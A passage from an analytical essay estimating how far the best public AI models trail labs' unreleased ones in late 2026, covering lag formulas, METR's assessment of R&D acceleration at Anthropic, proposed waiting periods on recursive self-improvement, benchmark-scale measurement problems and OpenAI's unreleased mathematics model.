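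GPT-4 and Mythos Preview also had long lags. This is probably not a coincidence, since a model from a new and larger training run is more likely both to exceed the trend and to alarm its developer enough to delay its release. The formula treats the lag and the scatter as unrelated. If they rise together, the formula's largest errors will be underestimates of the gap, and they will occur when a lab is holding back an unusually strong model.

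### The typical error

The four once-hidden models are too few to estimate the method's error reliably, but Epoch AI's published scores allow a larger test. Suppose the labs had held every record-setting model for exactly three months before releasing it. The internal frontier on any day would then have been the public frontier three months later, which can be read from those scores.

Over the 628 days from 12 September 2024 to 1 June 2026, the gap averaged 3.7 points. The formula gives 3.5, which is very close to that average.

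The formula does much worse on individual days. The gap was zero on some days and reached 6.6 points in January and February 2026, when the best public model was GPT-5.2 Pro and the labs would already have had GPT-5.5 Pro. The formula missed by 1.5 points on average and came within two points on about two days out of three. These figures somewhat understate its error, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the same scores. The check also gives the internal models the same scatter as the public ones, which seems too little, judging by Mythos Preview.

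An estimate of 3.5 points for a three-month lag should therefore carry a typical error of at least 1.5 points, or about 40%, in either direction. The range should extend further upward because the measured gap was 1.5 to 2 times the predicted gap for Mythos Preview and about twice the predicted gap for GPT-4. A gap of 7 points would not be surprising if a lab has recently finished a much larger training run.

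## Whether the public trend holds inside the labs

The trend rate comes from released models, so the formula assumes that the models inside the labs improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's study of public scores found that progress has sped up, but this could happen without faster research if the labs began to release models sooner.

### How a changing lag distorts the slope

The two rates match as long as the lag is constant. If the lag changes, so does the public slope:

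observed slope = r(1 − dL/dt)

Here r is the internal trend rate and dL/dt is the number of months the lag grows each month. If the lag grows from two months to five over a year, dL/dt is 0.25 and the public trend is a quarter slower than the internal one. If the lag shrinks from five months to two over a year, the public trend is a quarter faster.

Release dates alone therefore can't show whether the labs are improving faster or releasing models sooner. Suppose the public slope rises from 14 ECI points a year to 17.5. The labs may have sped up to 17.5 points a year with a constant lag of three months, which would widen the hidden gap from 3.5 points to 4.4. Or they may still be improving at 14 points a year but have cut the lag from five months to two over a year, which would narrow the gap from 5.8 points to 2.3.

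This distortion matters less over long periods, because a lag of a few months can't shrink by more than a few months. A three-month change spread over two years alters the average slope by only an eighth. Changes in the lag therefore affect Epoch AI's two-year trend fairly little, but a two-year average is also slow to reflect a change in the pace of research. Detecting that change early requires scores and dates from inside a lab.

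### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

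*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and relied on benchmark scores and other records that Anthropic supplied.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's private version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. METR's overall estimate for Anthropic, the twofold speed-up mentioned earlier, also draws on other evidence, and the team was not unanimous about it.

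When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later speed-up look larger. The internal frontier covers the whole industry, so 1.4 arguably suits the hidden-gap calculation better than 1.9. But if rivals' scores depend more on benchmark tuning, 1.4 is the less reliable figure.

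Both ratios compare recent progress with earlier progress, but the formula's assumption is about how internal models compare with public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) comes closer to that comparison in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

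Taken at face value, these two figures put internal progress about 12% ahead of what the earlier data implied. A lag that grew by 1.3 months over the year would produce the same difference, but so could the way METR dated the models. Brinsa reports that METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If it dated the public models by their release, the unreleased ones appear on the graph one release lag too early relative to the public ones. With a two-month lag, a line from a public model to an unreleased one plotted a year later would show 14 months of progress in 12, so its slope would be a sixth too steep. METR's data are therefore good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weak evidence that its internal models are improving faster than its public ones.

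In a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a less dramatic reading also fits the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the unreleased models on the graph share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. These pairs offer a rare look at the gap between internal and public models at a single lab, but only on release days, when the gap is usually smallest.

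METR's staff guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic's employees did not agree on the share. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Even the redacted report is more precise than what Anthropic had published before. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its companion *Review of the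 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Converting a lag when the rate has changed

Multiplying Epoch AI's 14 points a year by 1.9 to get a current internal rate of 26.6 points a year would count part of the speed-up twice. The 14-point trend runs from September 2024 to September 2026, so about 11 of its 24 months already fall in the faster period.

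Suppose the frontier rose at a steady slow rate for 13 months and then 1.9 times as fast for 11 months, averaging 14 points a year overall. Then:

slow rate = 14 × 24 / (13 + 1.9 × 11) = 9.9 points a year

The fast rate is 1.9 times this, or 18.8 points a year. At that rate, a three-month lag equals 4.7 points, compared with 3.5 at the average rate and 6.7 with the mistaken multiplication. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other ratios.

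| Speed-up since October 2025 | Rate before, points a year | Rate after, points a year | Three-month gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| × 1.1 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| × 1.4 | 11.8 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| × 1.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| × 2.9 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 5.4 |

The gap varies by less than two points across the table, even though the ratio is very uncertain. The total gain over the two years is fixed, so a larger speed-up also means slower progress before October 2025.

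The calculation applies ratios from Anthropic's index to the public one, and public scores provide a rough check on that approach. If the industry's rate had risen from 9.9 to 18.8 points a year in October 2025, a straight line fitted to the two years of scores would be about two points too high in the middle and two points too low at each end. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, was 2.2 points below Epoch AI's line, which is consistent with this. But the two models that set records in September 2026 should both have been about two points above the line, and Claude Fable 5.1 was about a point below it while GPT-6 Astra was only about a point above. This pattern fits a smaller speed-up better, perhaps the factor of 1.4 that METR found for all developers. A rate of 14 to 19 points a year covers both possibilities.

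If the rate changes during the hidden period, the correct calculation adds up the progress month by month:

hidden gap = sum of the internal monthly gains over the L months before today

On 1 December 2025, a three-month lag covered September, October and November. If the faster pace began on 1 October, internal models gained 0.8 points in September and 1.6 points in each of the next two months, for a gap of about 4 points. An outsider at the time would have estimated 2.5 points, because public models were still improving at the old rate of 9.9 points a year. A change of pace appears in public data one release lag late, so the formula is least accurate just after a change.

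When the rate climbs steadily, the error is smaller. If the rate, in points per year, rises by *a* each year, the gap exceeds the estimate from the latest public rate by *aL*²/2, where *L* is the lag in years. A rate that climbs from 10 to 19 over a year would add only 0.3 points to the gap for a three-month lag, 1.1 for a six-month lag, and 3.1 for o1's ten-month lag. Acceleration within the hidden months is therefore a minor problem for most models, but a serious one for any that a lab holds back for most of a year.

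Total growth in time horizons, measured in doublings, is the sum of each month's growth. A month adds a quarter of a doubling when the doubling time is 4 months, and nearly a third when it is 3.2 months. METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months already reflects much of the faster progress, so dividing it by 1.9 would repeat the double counting.

### When hidden models speed up research

The formula treats the lag and the rate as separate inputs, but they may affect each other because labs use unreleased models to build the next ones. Withholding a model prevents rivals from using it but does not slow its developer's research, since the staff already have it.

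OpenAI has published some figures on its reliance on AI. According to Liberty, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, though research was obviously not moving 3.1 times as fast. On 8 September, five days after Astra's limited launch, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a next-generation model that it called "significantly more capable" than Astra. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have had something better by the time the public could begin to catch up with them. Liberty asks whether a private lead of this kind compounds faster than it spreads to competitors.

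Anthropic's evidence is similar. Its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, even this imperfect measure implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

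Doubling a researcher's output would not double the rate of AI progress. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how large the effect on researchers must be.

If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute, so they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra puts the necessary factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and the growth rates for effective compute given earlier would make it about 3.4. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that weights labour and experimental compute equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each:

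pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

Tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much research labour if the compute for experiments stays fixed. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

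Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to holding experimental compute fixed. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. His preferred equation gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling experimental compute as well makes it four times as fast. Allowing for this extra compute brings the share due to AI below half, compared with METR's 80%. The two estimates measure partly different things, because the extra compute would be a response to AI's usefulness. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, since a lab can spend more on experiments without its final training runs growing faster.

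The dispute affects how strongly withholding models is linked to faster progress. If AI labour is the main cause of faster progress, a lab that withholds a better model gains speed that its rivals can't buy. If experimental compute is the main cause, a rival with enough money can keep up even with a slightly older model.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, took METR's result to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. Either they had badly underestimated how much AI would speed up its own progress, or METR's estimate is too high.

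Feedback is especially hard to detect if the lag grows at the same time. Suppose a lab's internal rate rises from 14 points a year to 20 while its lag lengthens from two months to four over about seven months. During this period, the slope formula gives an observed rate of about 20 × (1 − 0.3), or 14 points a year, so the public trend barely changes even though the hidden gap grows from 2.3 points to 6.7. Patel's forecast of a widening gap also combines faster progress with longer delays.

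### What waiting periods would cost the labs

Forecasters have recently modelled this feedback to see what would happen if labs had to wait before using a new model for research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment and has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

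Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at a later milestone, superintelligence, but used the same project's takeoff model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
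|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
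| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would presumably have less effect.

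The table shows that a calendar delay is different from the progress a lab loses. When the public waits 60 days for a model, the public frontier stands still while the internal one advances, so the public falls behind by 60 days of progress. Gould and Bostock explain that when a lab can't yet use its newest model for research, its researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

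Suppose research speed doubles with every 15-point improvement in the model researchers use. At 18.8 points a year, a model that is 60 days older is about 3 points weaker, so a lab working with it would be about 13% slower than one without a waiting period. In the first 60 days, the lab would lose about eight days of progress.

The loss builds up, however, because slower research produces a weaker model, which in turn slows the next stage of research. The estimated delay therefore grows with the distance to the milestone. A 60 to 90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by roughly its own length, and a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about twice its length. Shorter waits cause slightly more delay per day of waiting in Gould and Bostock's results, with 2.6 days of delay for each day of a 14-day wait and 2.1 for each day of a 60-day one.

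The six-week delay to pretraining sets the lab back so little because staff keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the better ones when the run starts. Lifland thinks his estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the delay.

Such a delay could still shrink the hidden gap temporarily. If a lab made no other improvements in those six weeks, its internal frontier would be about 2 points below the trend of 18.8 points a year. The later run would then make up most of the shortfall in a larger step. Until then, an outsider applying the trend rate would overestimate the gap, even though the lab had hardly slowed its research.

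The waiting period itself would do little to close the gap, because a lab could still test the new model while it waited, and the model would count towards the internal frontier from the start. Patel proposes an amendment that would let a lab use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for 90 days. The lab could still test a stronger model, but it would have to do its research with one the public already had.

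### Reasons to expect a steady or slower pace

Compute may limit how long the faster pace lasts. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. Its argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade. A lab can expand this training much faster than its total computing budget grows, but only while the training takes up a small share of that budget. METR's measurement of 20 November still showed tenfold yearly growth, though the prediction also covers 2027. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share may already be too high to double again.

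Spending on AI assistance may also approach a limit. dprkay read an OpenAI chart as showing that daily use by a researcher at the 90th percentile had doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 by mid-August. Even if OpenAI's own cost is only a tenth of that, a few more doublings would make the spending hard to sustain. Cheaper models would help, but dprkay expects the savings to delay the limit by only a few months.

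Diminishing returns are another reason for doubt. In Cotra's account, a lab that finds improvements faster also runs out of easy ones faster, while its human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep rising just to hold the new pace. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then raised their productivity no further, progress would gradually slow down again. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

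Some of the speed-up may also be a measurement artefact. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warned that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for others, which would inflate their scores. A constant bias would cancel out when METR divided the later slope by the earlier one, but a growing bias would look exactly like faster progress.

If internal progress slows, the formula will overestimate the gap for a while. Suppose the lag is three months, and three months ago the internal rate fell from 18.8 points a year to 10. The public trend would still show the old rate and imply a gap of 4.7 points, but the true gap would be 2.5.

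METR's result is also limited to well-specified tasks. Progress in AI research depends partly on judgement that is hard to grade, such as deciding whether a better test score reflects anything useful. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves at this judgement only a sixth as fast. This delays the model's date for AI surpassing top human experts at virtually all tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. The slower rate is assumed, but the 20-month delay shows how much the feedback argument depends on skills that neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon measures well.

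## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal steps in capability

With a three-month lag, the best internal model is 3.5 ECI points ahead of the best public one, or can finish tasks about 1.8 times as long. Comparing these figures with last year's gap, or with the distance left to some dangerous capability, works only if a point, or a doubling of task length, represents the same amount of capability everywhere on its scale.

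### What different scales allow

Finishing places in a marathon form an *ordinal* scale. They show who beat whom, but the runner-up may have beaten the third-place runner by one second or by ten minutes. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an *interval* scale, on which equal differences represent equal changes, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is set at the freezing point of water. Length is a *ratio* scale, which has a true zero, so a six-metre rope is twice as long as a three-metre one.

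The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out these categories in 1946. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a scale's type depends on which changes to the numbers preserve its structure. On an interval scale, you can multiply every value by a positive constant and then add any constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, you can make any change that keeps the order. Three models with scores of 160, 163 and 166 could just as well have scores of 160, 161 and 190, so the size of a three-point gap would mean nothing in itself.

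The same paper's example of an interval scale is a capability score from item response theory, the branch of exam statistics that inspired the ECI. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites researchers who argue that such scores don't form an interval scale, because any order-preserving change to them gives an equally valid model. If they are right, outsiders can say that the internal frontier is ahead, but not by how much.

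### Why the intervals may not be real

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), the August essay that compares the ECI to IQ, makes the fullest case for doubting that equal steps on a scale are equal steps in capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would call them 50% better. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives an AI example. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems, its score rises by 20 percentage points whether its mathematics improved across the board or it picked up one skill that all 60 problems needed.

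The ECI combines many benchmarks, but the spacing of its scale depends on the S-shaped curve it assumes between capability and score. Under that curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% are each one unit of capability. The scores alone don't show that these gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points are equal gains in capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives a practical reason for the curve. Scores should rise roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy, and the curve is a smooth approximation of that pattern. According to Lewis, the paper also tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two shapes fitted almost equally well, explaining about 86% and 87% of the variation.

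Lewis concedes that the choice between these shapes hardly affects the broad trend. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank leaves a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. But the choice can change small distances, such as the one between two neighbouring models, and the hidden gap is a small distance. A high correlation across years of progress is therefore weak evidence that the last 3.5 points represent as much capability as 3.5 points elsewhere on the scale.

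A more serious assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

Lewis also finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new tests involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. Part of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore be due to the change in tests, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. This is a bigger problem when comparing the old rate of 6 points a year with the recent rate of 14 than when comparing a public model with an internal one on the same tests in the same month.

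### The same progress on different axes

The ECI frontier climbs in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon rises faster and faster. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, not far from METR's measured 3.6.

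Lewis argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. An adult who recalls a times table instantly might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly. Yet few would say the student is thousands of times better at maths. If Lewis is right, the exponential curve partly reflects how human task times grow with difficulty, and steady progress in AI would produce it.

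The choice of axis can even decide whether a gap is growing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, studied whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, but their reasoning also applies to public and internal models. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model must get every step right, and it fails each one independently with probability ε. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is:

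n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. The table shows a public model and an internal one three months ahead of it, assuming horizons keep growing tenfold a year.

| Measure | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Public model's error rate per step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Internal model's error rate per step | 0.56% | 0.056% |
| Gap in error rate, percentage points | 0.44 | 0.044 |
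| Public model's horizon, steps | 69 | 693 |
| Internal model's horizon, steps | 123 | 1,237 |
| Gap in steps | 54 | 544 |
| Ratio of horizons | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Over the year, the gap shrinks tenfold when measured by error rate, grows tenfold when measured in steps, and stays the same when measured as a ratio. Fogelson and colleagues advise choosing a measure based on what its user values. An engineer who checks the AI's code every few hours will notice less and less difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over longer and longer jobs will keep noticing it.

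Lewis argues against treating the time horizon as capability itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all the progress leading up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe of a routine update.

The size of the step in this example is uncertain. The low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which would shrink the step to 25 minutes. But the problem doesn't depend on these two models, because anything that doubles every 3.6 months gains as much in the latest 3.6 months as in its whole earlier history. Lewis allows that doubling task length might nearly double economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but considers the link loose.

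The test is therefore evidence against stating the hidden gap in hours. It doesn't show whether a ratio would be better, because using a ratio means counting every doubling as an equal step.

### Some doublings are easier than others

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 study of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve *f* that can rise at different speeds but never falls:

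log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

To check that their two flexible models weren't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The flexible models beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures, although the results for most individual AI models were too noisy to show a difference.

The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, 20-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 3-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

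This can make a gap in doublings misleading. A tenfold difference in horizon is 3.3 doublings, or a year of progress at METR's current rate. If each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty and β is 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, the better model succeeds 88% of the time on tasks that the other completes half the time. But if the whole stretch from 3 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as one ordinary doubling, the better model's success rate on those tasks is just 65%. An outsider who knew only the two horizons would report the same gap in both cases.

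Today's frontier models are well past the flat stretch, which mainly affected models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models in the study, the straight and flexible versions nearly coincide. *BRIDGE* (2026) also supports the straight line. It fitted a straight line to METR's tasks as a whole and found that the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability (α) without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities closely match the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), so METR's graph may be a better measure of ability than of task length. Equal steps on the ability scale have a definite meaning, because each one multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same factor. With β at 0.6, a three-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which raises a 50% chance of success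 to 62%. The most defensible way to read a gap in doublings is probably as a change in these odds.

The problem may return with longer tasks. METR's tasks reach about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the curve must stay straight beyond that. Suppose the best public model has a horizon of 20 hours. If the curve stays straight, an internal model three months ahead has a horizon of about 36 hours. If each further doubling takes twice as much improvement in ability as it would on a straight curve, the same lead in ability gives a horizon of only 27 hours. If each takes half as much, the horizon is 63 hours.

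### Stating the gap in months or in tasks

Stating the gap as staleness, meaning how long ago the best internal model was level with today's best public model, avoids most of these difficulties because it depends only on how models rank. If today's best public model is level with the best internal model of three months ago, the two stay level after any change to the scale that preserves the ranking. The 27-hour, 36-hour and 63-hour models in the last example are all three months ahead.

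Staleness has the opposite weakness, in that a three-month lag counts the same whether the labs spent it on small refinements or on something alarming. Someone who won't measure distances in capability also can't say that a month brings more progress now than it did in 2023, because that claim compares two such distances. Measuring staleness also requires a reliable way to tell when two models are equally capable, which was the difficulty with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

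Lewis points out that people can confidently rank some distances even without a proper unit. The United States and North Korea, for example, differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Anthropic also ranked two gaps when it called Model 2 a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. Its comparison is vague, but it doesn't rely on the ECI's curve.

The gap is more concrete when described by tasks that an internal model can do and no public model can. Lewis recommends arguing about specific capabilities wherever possible, and *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests tracking milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side. Lewis considers economic measures, such as what customers will pay for an upgrade, the least bad general summary. Those measures don't help here because outsiders can't buy an internal model.

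For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots the score to expect from a model at any ECI value. An outsider can use these curves to convert a 3.5-point ECI gap into an expected improvement on a particular test. Relabelling the index would not change that forecast, because the curves would be relabelled too. But the forecast still depends on the choice of test, as the earlier example of a hard and an easy benchmark showed.

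A list of tasks has no growth rate to multiply by a lag. It can show that a gap exists in one field, but it gives no estimate for other fields or for next month. Someone also has to see the hidden model do the task, which normally means the lab must choose to reveal it.

### Systems that one number describes badly

Even the order of models on a scale can mislead when they have different strengths. *AI Cartography* (2026) shows mathematically that two systems can have the same benchmark total but different profiles of ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field. A research prototype such as OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model could therefore be far ahead of every public model in mathematics but behind some of them on the ECI. In that case there is no single internal frontier, and an analyst should estimate the gap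 separately for each field.

A lab can also get more out of a model by using more computation on each question. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer. Then 20 independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 88% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues note that such gains usually continue over a substantial range before tailing off. The gains on METR's time horizon have so far tailed off sharply.

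If the lab does this with a released model, there is no hidden gap, but most customers still couldn't afford to reproduce the result. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether it came from a better model or from more computation, so a fair comparison of two models has to use the same amount of computation per question.

### Proofs from unreleased models

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed a hidden capability of the next-generation model mentioned earlier without releasing the model. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and was one of seven problems with a prize of $1 million each.

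The model had an exceptional compute budget. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reported that roughly 10,000 copies of it worked in parallel. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the copies found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

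It is unclear whether public models could have done the same. According to Willison, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, heavily using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, although Alpöge works at Anthropic and may have had access to unreleased versions of Claude. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so it had reason to think a solution was within reach. The internal system was clearly much faster, but this task doesn't clearly establish a difference in what internal and public models can do.

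OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, is better evidence about the model itself. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

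A large budget can't explain most of these results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average at about three hours of thinking time on ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and conclude that OpenAI can't have used another swarm of 10,000 agents. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total would be about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

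One important exception is a proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof ruled out zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. The most impressive result in a collection may therefore be the least representative of what the model can do with an ordinary amount of computation.

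To measure the gap using the October results, someone would have to give public models the same 4,000 problems and the same three hours for each. The internal model's lead would be modest if they solved 300 and enormous if they solved five. The public models would also have to have been trained before October, since later ones may have learned from the published proofs.

Published results can at least show that a capability existed by a certain date. OpenAI's internal system found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. If public models first do comparable work four months later, on new problems and with a similar budget, then they were at least four months behind in that kind of mathematics. The lag could be longer, because the internal system may have had the ability before anyone tried it on such a problem.

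Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of disclosure because anyone can check a proof without access to the model that found it. A lab whose model became much better at cyberattacks could not safely publish the attacks as evidence. Outsiders are therefore less likely to get such a demonstration in the fields where early warning matters most.

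## How far behind the public probably is in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the best public models were probably about two and a half months behind the best internal ones. At the current pace of progress that is 3.3 ECI points, but anything from about 1 to 9 points is plausible. People who follow the labs closely have argued for gaps near both ends of that range, with some evidence for each.

### The case for a small gap

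Redwood Research estimated how much more lab employees know than outsiders. It guessed that working at a leading AI company is as informative as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. The median answer from lab employees was similar, though it came from conversations rather than a proper survey.

The 2.5 months cover everything an employee learns, including how a lab trains its models to behave and how its managers react to bad news. Redwood thinks insiders are only slightly ahead of the public in what they know about capabilities, because competition forces labs to release models soon after testing them. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 for seven months when it had no close rival, but Redwood doubts it could wait that long again.

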